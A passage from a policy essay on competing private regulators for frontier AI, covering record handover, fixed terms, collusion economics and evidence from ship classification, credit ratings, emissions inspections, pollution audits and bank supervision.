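Run-off cover was evidently not the only obstacle. Dame Janet Paraskeva, speaking for the CLC, also blamed Covid and lender panels (the lists of law firms that mortgage lenders will work with). The CLC is also too specialised for firms that do other kinds of legal work, much as a regulator that tests only for biological risks couldn't replace one that tests for everything.

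There was little sign that law firms moved to escape strict oversight. The Legal Ombudsman, which handles complaints about lawyers, told Peplow and colleagues that it knew of no firms doing so. But up to 20 claims companies moved to the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) after the British government banned referral fees for personal injury claims in 2013, and their old regulator thought the ban was the main reason. When a company arrived, the SRA asked the old regulator for information, and the two regulators met every quarter to discuss problems. American banks have also changed supervisor to find a more lenient one.

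Losing one of its thousands of law firms has little effect on the SRA, whereas an AI regulator's fear of losing a client could affect its work even if developers rarely switched. Still, the rule that a new regulator must be able to get information from the old one would be useful in any market, because it makes an ordinary move easier without letting a firm hide its record.

### Carrying records to the next regulator

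If every regulator recorded a developer's past test results, known weaknesses and promised fixes in a common format, a new regulator could see what its predecessor had tested and check whether the problems had returned. It might then need weeks instead of months to understand the developer's systems.

The records given to the new regulator can often just describe each test and its results. They need not include the old regulator's testing software, because a regulator would have less reason to invent good tests if it had to give them to any rival that won a client from it. The new regulator should also repeat some of the important tests itself, in case the old regulator made mistakes.

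The old regulator should have to hand over the records to the new one, because a developer might leave out an embarrassing report. EU audit law requires an outgoing auditor to give its successor access to relevant information about the company and its latest audit, including its confidential reports to the company's audit committee.

California's new law doesn't go that far. Under AB 1405, an auditor must keep its documentation for at least ten years and give the client whatever is needed to show how it reached its results, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The client can pass this on to a new auditor, but the record-keeping rule doesn't require the client or the old auditor to do so. A developer could therefore withhold a bad report from its new auditor.

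SB 813 may make some changes of regulator cheaper. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, the state agency must try to avoid duplicated work, for example by accepting audits that a company has already commissioned to meet very similar requirements. Somebody still has to check what the earlier audit missed, or the weaknesses of a lenient audit could carry over into the new scheme.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would require both the developer and its IVO to keep each full assessment report and its supporting material for at least five years. Its verification provisions do not require an outgoing IVO to give anything to its successor. But the Under Secretary of Commerce would already have each report and could demand the supporting material, so the government would have access to much of what a new IVO needed.

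In the bill's separate yearly compliance audits, a developer could stop the auditor from copying or removing documents, or make it read them on the premises. These limits protect trade secrets, but they could leave an outgoing auditor with little to hand over. Developers have less freedom to restrict IVOs, because any security measures they impose on an IVO must be narrowly tailored. The Under Secretary could probably add a handover duty for IVOs without new legislation, since the bill allows other rules that are "reasonably necessary" to run the licensing scheme.

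### Keeping a certificate valid during the change

The European Union already has a procedure for companies that change private regulator. Article 58 of its Medical Device Regulation applies when a manufacturer moves a device from one notified body to another. The manufacturer and the new body must sign an agreement, and the old body must sign too where practicable. The agreement has to settle at least these points:

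- when the old certificates stop being valid
- how long the manufacturer may keep using the old body's identification number on its labels and advertising
- which documents will move, who owns them and how to keep them confidential
- when the new body takes over the work
- the last serial or batch number for which the old body is responsible

The old body must withdraw its certificates on the agreed date. If the new body's certificates are ready by then, the manufacturer can keep selling the device throughout the change. The agreement also makes clear which body is responsible if a device is faulty.

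The same procedure could work for AI, with model versions in place of batch numbers. The old regulator might remain responsible for every version released before 1 June, and the new one for later versions. But an AI model can change more often than a hip implant, and a developer may add new tools or remove safeguards without renaming the model, so the agreement would have to specify which changes count as a new version.

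The regulation also makes it harder to shop around for a lenient notified body. A manufacturer can't apply to two bodies at once for the same assessment. When it applies to a new one, it must declare any earlier application that another body refused or that it withdrew before a decision. If a manufacturer withdraws, the notified body must tell the others.

The FRONTIER Act has no similar procedure in its verification provisions. After an IVO recommended a fix, the developer would have 14 days to explain how it was responding, and the IVO would then have seven days to judge whether that was enough. The bill doesn't specify who would make that judgement if the developer changed IVO in the meantime. The Under Secretary could order a special assessment to check on the fix, but would first have to know that one was needed. A safer rule would keep the old IVO's findings in force until the new IVO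 had explained to the government in writing why each was resolved.

Developers also need protection when a regulator closes or loses its licence. If a notified body loses its status under the European rules, certificates it properly issued can remain valid for nine months. The national authority must first confirm that the devices pose no safety problem, and another notified body must take responsibility for them.

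A similar rule would help when a regulator is too large to shut down, because officials could revoke its licence without immediately stopping all its clients. But nine months could be a long time to rely on a discredited regulator's opinion of a frontier model. A government might instead allow 60 days and have its own experts test the riskiest models first.

### Fixed terms and public reasons

A fixed term would stop a developer from dropping its regulator halfway through a difficult investigation. EU law allows a company to dismiss its auditor during a term only for good reason, and a disagreement about accounting methods doesn't count. An AI regulator could have the same protection when it disagreed with a developer about a model's safety. The regulator also shouldn't be allowed to resign just before it had to deliver a bad report. The government could make exceptions, for example if the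 regulator repeatedly missed its deadlines.

Long contracts make it harder for new regulators to enter. If six developers had three-year contracts and two ended each year, a newcomer that needed three clients to break even could not do so until the second year, even if it won every contract on offer. If all six ended together, it could win three at once, but an existing regulator could also lose all its clients on the same day. Shorter contracts would help newcomers, but regulators would face renewal sooner, and with it the temptation to please their clients.

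A renewable term only delays the developer's threat to leave. A regulator in the last months of its contract may worry about losing the developer as much as one without a fixed term. The developer should therefore have to explain why it is changing regulator even if it waits until the contract ends.

American public companies must do something similar when they change auditors. They must announce the change within four business days and disclose any important disagreements with the old auditor from roughly the last two years. The old auditor then writes a letter stating whether it agrees with the company's account.

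For AI, the public version could leave out details that might help an attacker, while the government received the full explanations from both sides. A developer that left because its regulator was slow could ask the regulator to confirm that they had no unresolved safety dispute, which would avoid much of the suspicion that a change attracts. A developer that left over a dispute about a dangerous flaw would have to disclose the dispute or lie about it, and its former regulator could contradict the lie. The former regulator might still keep quiet to part on good terms, so officials should compare both explanations with that regulator's last few reports.

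## Would regulators collude with one another?

Rules that make regulators hand over records and answer for each lost client also bring them into regular contact. With only three or four regulators in the market, their managers would soon know one another well, and they might decide that competing for six developers wasn't worth the effort.

Hadfield and Clark give collusion one sentence and treat capture as a separate risk. A developer will probably complain if it is overcharged, but it has good reason to keep quiet if it has captured its regulator. Collusion could also hide capture, because regulators that had agreed to leave one another alone would have no reason to expose a rival that cheated for its client.

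Fees are only one of the things that regulators could agree on:

| Subject of the agreement | What it might look like | Who would probably complain |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | Every regulator asks for about $15 million a year | Developers |
| Clients | A developer's current regulator bids $13 million and all the others bid $20 million | The developer, if it sees the pattern |
| Investment | Nobody builds the software that would cut a six-week review to one night | Perhaps nobody, since clients never see what they are missing |
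| Strictness | All regulators use the same test and the same pass mark | Developers if the test is too hard, and perhaps nobody if it is too easy |
| Newcomers | A laboratory that the regulators share refuses to work for a new one | The newcomer |

### When an agreement on fees would last

Regulators could keep fees high without meeting. Each could see that the others charged $15 million and guess that a lower bid would start a price war. Economists call this tacit collusion. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, explains when it can last.

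Suppose n identical regulators charge the same high fee and together earn an extra profit of π a year, so each gets π/n. If one charges slightly less, it wins every client and earns all of π for a year. The others then cut their fees to cost, and nobody earns extra profit again.

The choice depends on how much a regulator cares about future profit. Its discount factor, δ, is the value today of a dollar that it will receive next year. If δ is 0.9, next year's dollar is worth 90 cents now. Keeping to the high fee for ever is then worth:

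**π/n × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = π ÷ [n(1 − δ)]**

Undercutting is worth π. The agreement lasts if keeping to it is worth at least as much, which means:

**δ ≥ 1 − 1/n**

Two regulators need a discount factor of at least 0.5 to sustain collusion, and five need at least 0.8. Collusion is harder to sustain with more regulators because each gets a smaller share of the profit and can take more from the others by cheating. The size of the profit doesn't affect these thresholds, so collusion is no harder to sustain in a richer market.

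If developers chose a regulator every year and δ were 0.9, as many as ten regulators could keep fees high. Frontier AI will probably support far fewer than ten. Licensing four regulators instead of two would therefore do little by itself to prevent collusion, though it would make it harder for them to reach an understanding. The condition shows only that collusion could last. Ivaldi and colleagues stress that the same firms might just as well compete, and that theory can't predict which they will do.

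Collusion is harder when contracts come up rarely. Suppose all developers choose a regulator on the same day, once every three years. A regulator that undercuts the others then earns three years of profit before they can respond. With an annual discount factor of 0.9, the discount factor between contests is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.729.

| Regulators | Discount factor needed | Lasts with yearly contracts (0.9)? | Lasts with three-year contracts (0.729)? |
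|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.667 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 0.75 | Yes | No |
| 5 | 0.8 | Yes | No |

Staggered contracts would undo most of this. If a third of the contracts ended each year, rivals could retaliate the next year, and the limit would return to ten regulators. Staggering contracts so that no regulator loses all its clients at once therefore also makes it easier for regulators to keep fees high.

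The calculation assumes that a regulator which undercuts the others can serve the whole market, which an AI regulator probably couldn't. If three regulators each had two clients and enough staff to serve three, undercutting would raise a regulator's profit by half instead of tripling it. The other two could still serve all six clients between them, so they could punish it by cutting their fees to cost. A discount factor of only one third would then sustain the agreement. A shortage of qualified staff therefore makes collusion easier, even with long contracts.

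Licensing has a similar effect because it keeps newcomers out. In another of Ivaldi and colleagues' examples, an outsider may enter in any period and charge only what the work costs. If this happens in half of the periods, two established sellers need a discount factor of 0.67 instead of 0.5 to keep colluding, because they have less future profit to lose from a price war. Connecticut's limit of five verifiers would remove the threat of entry once all five places were full.

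Rapid progress in testing would discourage collusion. A regulator that expected to have a far better test than its rivals next year would have less to fear from a price war and less to gain from sharing the market equally.

### Clients powerful enough to break an agreement

In 1955 and 1956, five drug companies each charged the American Veterans Administration $19.1884 for a bottle of the antibiotic tetracycline, on orders of up to 30,000 bottles. In October 1956, a military purchasing agency placed its first order, for 94,000 bottles. Two companies stuck to the usual price, but Bristol-Myers bid $18.97 and Lederle bid $11.

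*A dynamic theory of countervailing power* (Snyder, 1996) used this story to introduce a model of how large buyers weaken collusion. In the model, a buyer can save up its orders and place them all at once. A seller that undercuts the others then wins an unusually large sale, while the future profit it stands to lose stays the same. Sellers have to agree on a lower price to stop one another from cheating. The buyer may never have to delay its orders, because the possibility that it could is enough to hold the price down. Snyder (1998) applied the same reasoning to the sudden arrival of a large buyer.

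AI developers are large buyers, but those covered by the FRONTIER Act couldn't delay buying oversight to place a larger order later without risking the Act's daily fines. They could instead sign longer contracts or buy together. In Snyder's model, when two buyers merge, prices fall for the other buyers too. If three of six developers held a joint tender, a single bid could win half the market, which would strongly tempt a regulator to undercut the fee it had agreed on with its rivals.

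Joint buying has its own dangers. A regulator that lost the tender might have to close, which would leave fewer bidders the next time. Developers that bargained together over fees could also bargain together for easier tests.

Developers may not bother to break an agreement among regulators on fees, because doing so takes some effort and a fee of $15 million is tiny compared with what a frontier developer spends on AI. They would have more reason to fight an agreement that slowed down reviews, since a late product launch could cost them much more than the fee.

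### How regulators would catch a cheat

A regulator that loses a client may not know whether the new regulator charged less or was just faster. Ivaldi and colleagues explain that this uncertainty limits collusion. Colluding firms that can't see one another's prices have to respond to lost sales with a price war, or cheating would go unpunished, so they sometimes start one when the lost sales were only bad luck.

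If the government published every regulator's fees, developers could compare prices more easily, but regulators could also check whether their rivals were keeping to an agreement on prices. Competition authorities usually worry less about averages, or about figures that are a year or two old, but in a market this small even an average can reveal what a rival charges. Suppose six developers pay an average of $14 million, and one of two regulators charges its three clients $15 million each. That regulator can work out that its rival charges an average of $13 million. The government should probably collect fee data but keep it confidential. For the same reason, a developer's public explanation for changing regulator shouldn't mention the price.

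Working groups give regulators another way to enforce collusion. Ivaldi and colleagues point out that cooperating firms can withdraw their help from one that breaks a collusive agreement. If three regulators shared a biology laboratory, two of them could deny the third access if it cut its fees.

Firms have colluded over research, although Ivaldi and colleagues considered this "very unlikely" because firms can't easily see what their rivals are working on and the results are uncertain and slow to arrive. In a later case, in 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for an agreement with Daimler about cleaning diesel exhaust. Daimler escaped a fine because it had reported the agreement. At regular technical meetings, the carmakers had agreed on the size of the tanks for AdBlue, a fluid that removes harmful gases. They agreed not to compete by making cars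 cleaner than the law required, although they were able to do so.

A tank is easy to measure, so each company could tell whether the others were keeping to the agreement. AI regulators would struggle to agree on how much to invest in secret software, but they could agree that no review should take less than six weeks, or that none of them should test more often than the licence required.

Regulators could use out-of-date tests without having colluded. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a regulatory market in which private regulators decide whether to pay for good tools for detecting unsafe AI. Unless the government rewards them in the right way, each decides on its own not to, because the tools cost more than they bring in. In that case the government would have to change what it rewards, because there would be no cartel to break up.

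### The ship inspectors' club

Classification societies are private bodies that write rules for building ships, check that shipyards follow them, and inspect the ships throughout their working lives. Shipowners choose a society and pay its fees, and governments authorise many societies to carry out official safety inspections. The industry therefore looks much like a regulatory market, although it has thousands of clients.

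The leading societies belong to the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), which had ten members in 2009. Membership matters commercially because many marine insurers prefer ships that an IACS member has approved.

The European Commission raided several societies in January 2008 on suspicion of anti-competitive practices, Reuters reported in *EU regulators set to close antitrust case against IACS* (2009). The concerns the Commission later published, in its press release *Antitrust* (2009), were that IACS might have kept other societies from joining, taking part in its technical working groups, and seeing the background documents to its rules. Outsiders might then have had to comply with rules without knowing the reasons for them.

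IACS disagreed with the Commission's preliminary view but offered to change its practices for five years, according to a notice from the European Commission (2009). The promises, in IACS's *Case COMP/39416 Ship Classification*, went into some detail:

- IACS would publish its membership criteria and apply them equally to everyone, and an independent board would hear appeals.
- Outside auditors would take over from IACS's own staff in checking whether a society met its quality standards.
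- Non-members could join working groups, with the same information and the same right to speak as members.
- IACS would publish its technical rules and background documents when members received them, and anyone could use the rules free of charge.

The Commission made these promises binding in October 2009 and closed the case without deciding whether IACS had broken the law. It imposed no fine, but could fine IACS up to 10 per cent of its turnover if IACS broke a promise.

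Three more societies joined within two years, the Indian register in 2010 and the Croatian and Polish registers in 2011. The Indian and Croatian registers had already been associate members, so the new rules may have helped established outsiders more than new ones. An applicant still needed "extensive documented experience" of assessing how ships are designed and built, which a start-up couldn't have. A similar rule for AI regulators would sound sensible, but it would keep out nearly every firm not already in the market.

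Auditors have provided clearer examples of fee-fixing, which wasn't among the Commission's published concerns. Italy's competition authority ruled in 2000 that the country's six largest audit firms had coordinated their fees. In 2017 it fined the Italian arms of the Big Four about €23 million for dividing among themselves a public tender for help checking how authorities spent EU money. Professional standards and a reputation for independence evidently don't stop firms from colluding when only a few can do the work.

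### Agreeing to be strict

IACS has always maintained that cooperation among its members serves safety at sea, according to Agence Europe's *Commission accepts IACS' pledges on ship classification* (2009). This is a good argument, because thinner steel can save a shipyard a lot of money, and a society that approves lighter hulls can win business from stricter ones. Since April 2006, IACS members have applied common minimum rules to the hulls of new double-hull oil tankers and bulk carriers, so a shipyard can't get below that minimum by choosing a different member.

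AI regulators could do the same. Suppose three regulators each want developers to install a $5 million safeguard, but each fears losing clients if it insists. If all three insist, developers can't avoid the safeguard by switching regulators, so they install it. This is an agreement not to compete, and it benefits the public. But the same three regulators could also agree on what to charge for checking the safeguard.

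One way to tell a safety agreement from a cartel is to ask whether members may exceed the agreed standard. IACS sets minimum requirements and leaves each member free to be stricter. Around 2001, three of its largest members, Lloyd's Register, Det Norske Veritas and ABS, announced a tougher safety regime of their own (Lloyd's List, 2009). The carmakers' agreement instead discouraged anyone from going beyond the legal minimum. AI regulators that agreed to run at least 500 tests on every model would be setting a minimum, but if they agreed to run no more than 500, they would be protecting themselves from a more thorough rival.

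Outsiders also need a fair chance to meet the standard. Lloyd's List mentions fears that the three strict societies would form a "super-IACS", and smaller societies had some reason to worry that they might not be able to join it. A common AI test should be open to any licensed regulator, including one that catches the same dangers with a different method. If the test only works with software the founding members own, it protects their business whether or not it makes models safer.

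Companies can use safety rules to hurt competitors. In 1971 a committee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers issued a letter suggesting that a new safety device for boilers didn't meet the society's code. The committee's vice-chairman worked for the leading maker of competing devices and had helped draft the inquiry that prompted the letter. His company's salesmen used the letter to discourage customers from buying the new device. The US Supreme Court held the society liable in 1982. An AI regulator with a seat on a testing committee could discredit a rival's method in a similar way, so someone without a stake in the result should hear the rival's appeal.

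Regulators can agree on a test without discussing fees, clients or investment plans. A government could ban those subjects, require minutes and send an official to every meeting. However, official involvement might help the regulators claim the legal immunity that some private bodies have when they act under state authority. Regulators should be able to send each other urgent warnings about a dangerous model without waiting for a meeting, but they could copy those warnings to the government.

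Even an honest agreement on tests can make it easier for regulators to settle on a fee without discussing it. If they all run the same test with about the same number of staff, each can estimate the others' costs. Their services also become more alike, and firms that sell nearly the same thing find it easier to coordinate on price. A common minimum set of tests that covers only the most dangerous capabilities would leave regulators more room to differ.

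The government could avoid much of the problem by writing the minimum standard into the licence. Regulators would then not need to agree on it, and a developer couldn't escape it by switching regulators. This is easier to do for an accident rate than for a principle like "high confidence", because the people who know most about which tests would justify that confidence may all work for the regulators.

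Like an agreement on fees, an agreement to be strict is fragile because each regulator could win clients by breaking it. Leniency would also be harder to detect than a fee cut. A lower fee appears in a contract, but if a regulator accepts a weak explanation for a failed test, its rivals may never find out. Regulators could therefore keep their fees high while breaking their promises to be strict, and only officials who repeated some of the tests themselves would be likely to notice.

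## Does competition among regulators raise or lower standards?

Competition may keep regulators from colluding to overcharge developers, but too much of it may lead them to approve dangerous models. If leniency wins clients, keeping several regulators in business could do more harm than good.

Hadfield and Clark rely on the licence to prevent this, because it requires every regulator to achieve the same outcome. The licence works only if the government can tell which regulators achieve it. If it can't, a regulator can fall short, keep its licence and win clients by asking less of them.

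### Harms that officials can count

Suppose the self-driving cars under a strict regulator have 1,000 accidents a year, and those under a lenient one have 1,200 over the same distance. Luck would almost never produce a gap that large, so officials could spot the lenient regulator within a year and threaten to revoke its licence.

Catastrophes are too rare for officials to judge regulators by how many their clients cause. Suppose two regulators each oversee two frontier developers. Each of the strict regulator's clients has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and each of the lenient regulator's clients has a 3 per cent chance. After ten years, the strict regulator has an 82 per cent chance of a clean record. The lenient one still has a 54 per cent chance, so officials will probably have seen no sign that its clients are three times as dangerous.

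Officials could instead measure something that happens more often. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard under which a generative AI model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions it shouldn't answer and no more than 5 per cent of a set it should. Anyone with the questions can check the result. But a developer can train its model to do well on the test, and a regulator whose licence depended on the scores would have a reason to help. Clark and Hadfield recall that carmakers built software that detected emissions tests and changed how the car ran during them.

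Staged attacks are harder to prepare for. In Hadfield and Clark's example of drones with facial recognition, the government tests a regulator's procedures by trying to break into the algorithms or data. A government team could also try to get help with a biological weapon from models that private regulators had approved. If it succeeded in 9 out of 50 attempts on one regulator's clients and 2 out of 50 on another's, officials could compare the two regulators without waiting for a real attack. But the test would cover only the kinds of attack the team had thought of, and the government would need to employ some of the experts it had hoped the market would supply.

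The licence can therefore set the level of safety only as far as officials can measure it. Where officials can't measure it, regulators may compete on strictness as well as on cost and method. Studies of older markets give some idea of whether regulators would compete to be stricter or more lenient.

### What happened to credit ratings when Fitch grew

A company that sells bonds usually pays an agency to rate how likely it is to repay them. The company wants a high rating so it can borrow more cheaply, but investors want an accurate one. S&P and Moody's dominated this business until Fitch, a much smaller agency, got money from new owners in 1989 and grew through mergers from 1997.

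Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used Fitch's growth to study competition. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than a tenth of corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Between 1995–2000 and 2001–2006, its average share rose from 17 to 42 per cent in real estate, but only from 12 to 15 per cent in air, water, truck and pipeline transport. Becker and Milbourn could therefore compare industries where S&P and Moody's faced a strong new rival with those where they didn't.

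The two older agencies gave higher ratings where Fitch had a larger share. Their ratings also became less closely related to bond yields, the returns investors demand for taking a risk. S&P's ratings became worse at predicting which companies would default. In one version of the test, companies with low ("speculative") ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with high ("investment grade") ratings when competition was weak, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was strong.

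Becker and Milbourn suggest that competition made a good reputation less valuable. For example, suppose an agency can earn $2 million by inflating a rating, with a 10 per cent chance that investors find out and it loses all its future profits. If those profits are worth $30 million, it expects to lose $3 million and stays honest. If a new rival cuts those profits to $15 million, it expects to lose only $1.5 million and inflates the rating. The chance of discovery matters just as much. In credit rating it is low because defaults are uncommon and may come years later, and AI catastrophes would give even less feedback on a regulator's standards.

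The main doubt is whether Fitch caused the change. It may have grown fastest in industries whose companies were becoming safer in ways their accounts didn't show, in which case ratings would have risen anyway. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, controlled for hidden differences between industries, found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings, and concluded that competition had not inflated ratings.

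Becker and Milbourn had tried to rule out such explanations. Fitch's share wasn't related to an industry's profits or to growth in its borrowing. Companies' accounts predicted default just as well in industries where Fitch was strong, so those industries hadn't become harder to judge. The results also held when they replaced Fitch's actual share with one predicted from its 1995 share. Bae and colleagues' reply weakens the claim about inflated ratings more than the claim about predicting defaults, but the evidence on corporate bonds remains disputed.

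Ratings of government debt suggest that the effect of competition depends on the rival. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* covers 2000 to 2016 and finds that the established agencies' ratings were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained share. DBRS seems to have used lenient ratings to win business. Pressure from the agencies' own supervisors made inflated ratings less likely.

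*Looking at Credit-Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* (2014) cites a 2007 memorandum in which Raymond McDaniel, the head of Moody's, suggested that competition might penalise good ratings. Moody's was one of the two companies with the most to lose from new rivals, but Becker and Milbourn's results are consistent with his suggestion.

### A new rival that was stricter

Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips (2012), in *Information effect of entry into credit ratings market*, found that a new rating agency competed by setting higher standards. A.M. Best had long been the main agency rating American insurance companies. When S&P entered that market, it required more of an insurer than A.M. Best did for a similar grade, and it attracted insurers that were better than average for their A.M. Best grade.

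An agency with no rivals can give insurers of different quality the same grade. Suppose one insurer has a 0.2 per cent chance of failing in a year and another has a 1 per cent chance, but both have an A. The safer insurer would like to show its customers that it is better. A new agency can sell it that proof by giving an A only to insurers with less than a 0.5 per cent chance of failing.

This is the most encouraging precedent for competing AI regulators. A hospital choosing between two AI systems might prefer the one that had passed a harder test, which would give developers a reason to hire strict regulators. But a developer gains nothing from hiring a strict regulator if customers, insurers and courts treat every licensed regulator's approval as equal. Hadfield and Clark's licence could even encourage them to do so, because it is supposed to guarantee that all regulators achieve the same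 outcome. A government could help by publishing how far each regulator goes beyond the minimum.

The safest developers would gain most from a strict regulator, while those with something to hide would stay with a lenient one. This sorting is tolerable in insurance, where customers who read the ratings can avoid the weaker insurers. The public can't avoid a catastrophe by using a safer developer's model, so the regulator of the riskiest developer matters most.

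Private assessors can also be stricter than the government. *Who monitors climate risk of financial institutions?* (Basten and Kartasheva, 2025) shows that the rating agency A.M. Best assesses insurers' exposure to natural catastrophes better than American regulators' capital rules do. Its ratings led insurers to manage the risk better, though its influence had limits. Storms and earthquakes are rare in any one place, but insurers have long records of them from around the world, while AI regulators have no comparable records to learn from.

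### How two honest raters can be worse than one

Leniency can also spread without any regulator lowering its standards. In *The Credit Ratings Game* (2012), Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro modelled a company that can see an agency's rating before deciding whether to buy it. If the company dislikes the rating, it can leave it unpublished and ask another agency. Some investors understand this and are suspicious of a bond with only one rating, but others trust whatever rating they see.

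In a simple example, each agency honestly studies a bond and rates it correctly 80 per cent of the time, and the agencies' mistakes are independent. The company needs only one good rating and hides any bad ones.

| Agencies the company can ask | Bad bonds that get a good rating | Good bonds that fail to get one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 4% |
| 5 | 67% | Less than 0.1% |

With five agencies, two-thirds of the bad bonds get through, even though every agency is as careful as before. Trusting investors then buy bonds they would have avoided with only one agency. This is why Bolton and colleagues found that a single agency could serve investors better than two.

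Shopping around also helps good bonds that one agency has misjudged, so it isn't always harmful. It would likewise help a hiring app that one regulator had unfairly failed. For frontier models, though, wrongly approving a dangerous model could be far worse than delaying a safe one, so the middle column of the table matters more.

The agencies in the model can also lie by inflating a rating, and they weigh the fee they would earn against the damage to their reputation if the bond fails. They are more likely to inflate when more investors are trusting, because a good rating is then worth more to the company that buys it. They are also more likely to inflate in economic booms, when fewer bonds fail and reveal that a rating was inflated.

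Bolton and colleagues recommend that companies pay for a rating before they know what it is, and that every rating be made public. A company would then save nothing by rejecting a bad rating and couldn't hide it. Similarly, under the FRONTIER Act, the IVO's findings go to the government and the developer at the same time. But a developer could still talk to several IVOs before signing a contract, describe a safeguard it would rather not install, and choose the IVO that seemed least concerned about leaving it out.

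Much also depends on how the people who use ratings combine them. Until July 2005, a leading bond index used the lower rating when S&P and Moody's disagreed about whether a bond was investment grade. Becker and Milbourn report that it then switched to the middle of three ratings, including Fitch's, so a good rating from Fitch could lift such a bond out of the "junk" category. An AI developer with two regulators would have much less reason to look for a lenient one if the government always acted on the stricter assessment.

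### Garages that pass too many cars

Like Britain, New York State licenses private garages to inspect cars, and drivers choose which garage to use. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues analysed 28 million emissions tests from more than 11,000 of these garages.

Garages with more competitors nearby passed considerably more cars. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed, presumably because the customer had somewhere else to go. New garages seemed to use leniency to attract their first customers. Thomas Hubbard's earlier study of inspections in California, *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (2002), found that drivers were 30 per cent more likely to return to a garage that had passed their car than to one that had failed it.

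The New York study shows a correlation, and areas with many garages could differ from areas with few in ways that it missed. But cleaner cars in the areas with many garages would not obviously explain why garages there also lost more of the customers whose cars they failed.

New York restricted what garages could charge for a test, so garages had fewer honest ways to compete. Hadfield and Clark's private regulators could attract clients with lower fees and faster reviews, which might make leniency less tempting. In frontier AI, fees are probably too small for a discount to matter much to a developer. Speed would matter more, and a regulator with better software could offer it honestly, but a regulator could also finish sooner by testing less.

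Drivers suffer only a tiny part of the harm from their own pollution, so they care more about passing an emissions test than about getting an accurate result. They might want a more careful inspector for their brakes, because brake failure could hurt them. Likewise, a developer cares more about passing an inspection than about its accuracy when most of the harm from its models would fall on other people. It has much more reason to choose a good inspector when it would likely be the one harmed, as in the theft of its model.

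### Changing the rules for pollution auditors

The Indian state of Gujarat has required many polluting factories to submit yearly environmental audits since 1996. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system, and published the results as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

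The experiment ran for two years and involved 473 factories. About half of them, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers changed several things together:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

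Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories broke the limit for particles in their smoke, but independent engineers who measured the smoke found that 59 per cent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that the auditors chose numbers that would satisfy the regulator.

Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report wrongly that a factory was within the pollution limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from hiring better people. The factories also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest ones cut it most. They apparently did so because the government might now find out how much they polluted.

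This is stronger evidence than the studies of ratings and garages because the factories that got the new system were chosen at random. It shows that private oversight can be honest when auditors don't depend on the companies they assess. But the new rules were introduced together, so the experiment can't separate the effects of assignment, pay and checking. It also didn't change the number of auditors, so it is better evidence about what auditors compete for than about whether they should compete.

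Officials overseeing AI could copy Gujarat's random checks more easily than they could measure the risk of a catastrophe. A government team could repeat one in ten of a regulator's tests on the same version of the model. This would expose a regulator that had made up its findings or tested carelessly, but not one that had honestly run the wrong tests. In Gujarat, by contrast, an engineer could measure the smoke itself.

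### Banks that choose their supervisor

American banks can choose a national or a state licence, and their choice affects which public agencies supervise them. In *Is Three a Crowd?* (2003), Richard Rosen studied banks that had changed federal supervisor and concluded that competition among supervisors was mostly beneficial. Banks tended to earn higher returns after switching, with no matching rise in failures. A bank that had changed its business may have switched to a supervisor that understood it better.

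Rosen's data ended before the crisis of 2008, which made competition among regulators look much worse. Even a public supervisor can become reluctant to upset a large client whose fees it needs. Washington Mutual, a savings bank, paid 12 to 15 per cent of the income of its supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), a report by US Senate investigators. The investigators found that the agency had identified serious problems at the bank for years without forcing it to fix them. Washington Mutual collapsed in 2008, and Congress later abolished the agency.

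Supervisors can also apply the same rulebook differently. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) showed this by comparing examinations of state-licensed banks. A federal agency and a state agency take turns examining many of these banks on a fixed schedule, so a bank can't choose which one examines it in a given year.

Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating about twice as often as state examiners. Banks also reported more bad loans after federal examinations. More banks failed where state examiners were especially lenient compared with federal ones. State agencies' concern for the local economy and their weaker resources seemed to explain some of the leniency. The study found little sign that examiners were lenient because they hoped to work for the banks.

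The schedule let researchers compare two supervisors of the same bank without waiting for it to fail. A private AI regulator and a government team could similarly take turns examining a developer. If the government team kept finding serious flaws that the private regulator had accepted six months earlier, officials would have good evidence that the private regulator was lenient. This would work with five developers or with hundreds, although chance would affect the results more if there were few examinations.

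The banking evidence is mixed, so it doesn't show that letting firms choose their regulator generally leads to leniency. It does suggest that such choice can look harmless until a crisis. Rosen looked at bank failures, which are easier to count than AI catastrophes, and many of the risks that banks and their supervisors missed became visible only after his study.

### A model of competing AI regulators

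Bova, Di Stefano and Han use a model of AI regulation to explain why regulators may keep using poor tools even without colluding, and to test which government payments could persuade them to buy better ones. The model has two groups of players, private regulators and AI companies. A regulator first decides whether to invest in good tools for detecting unsafe AI. The companies see its decision and then choose how to behave.

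The companies race in pairs to bring a new AI capability to market. A company that cuts corners moves 1.5 times as fast as a safe one but has a 60 per cent chance of a disaster that wipes out its gains. A regulator with good tools catches a corner-cutting company 60 per cent of the time and slows it to half the speed of a safe one, while a regulator without them catches nobody.

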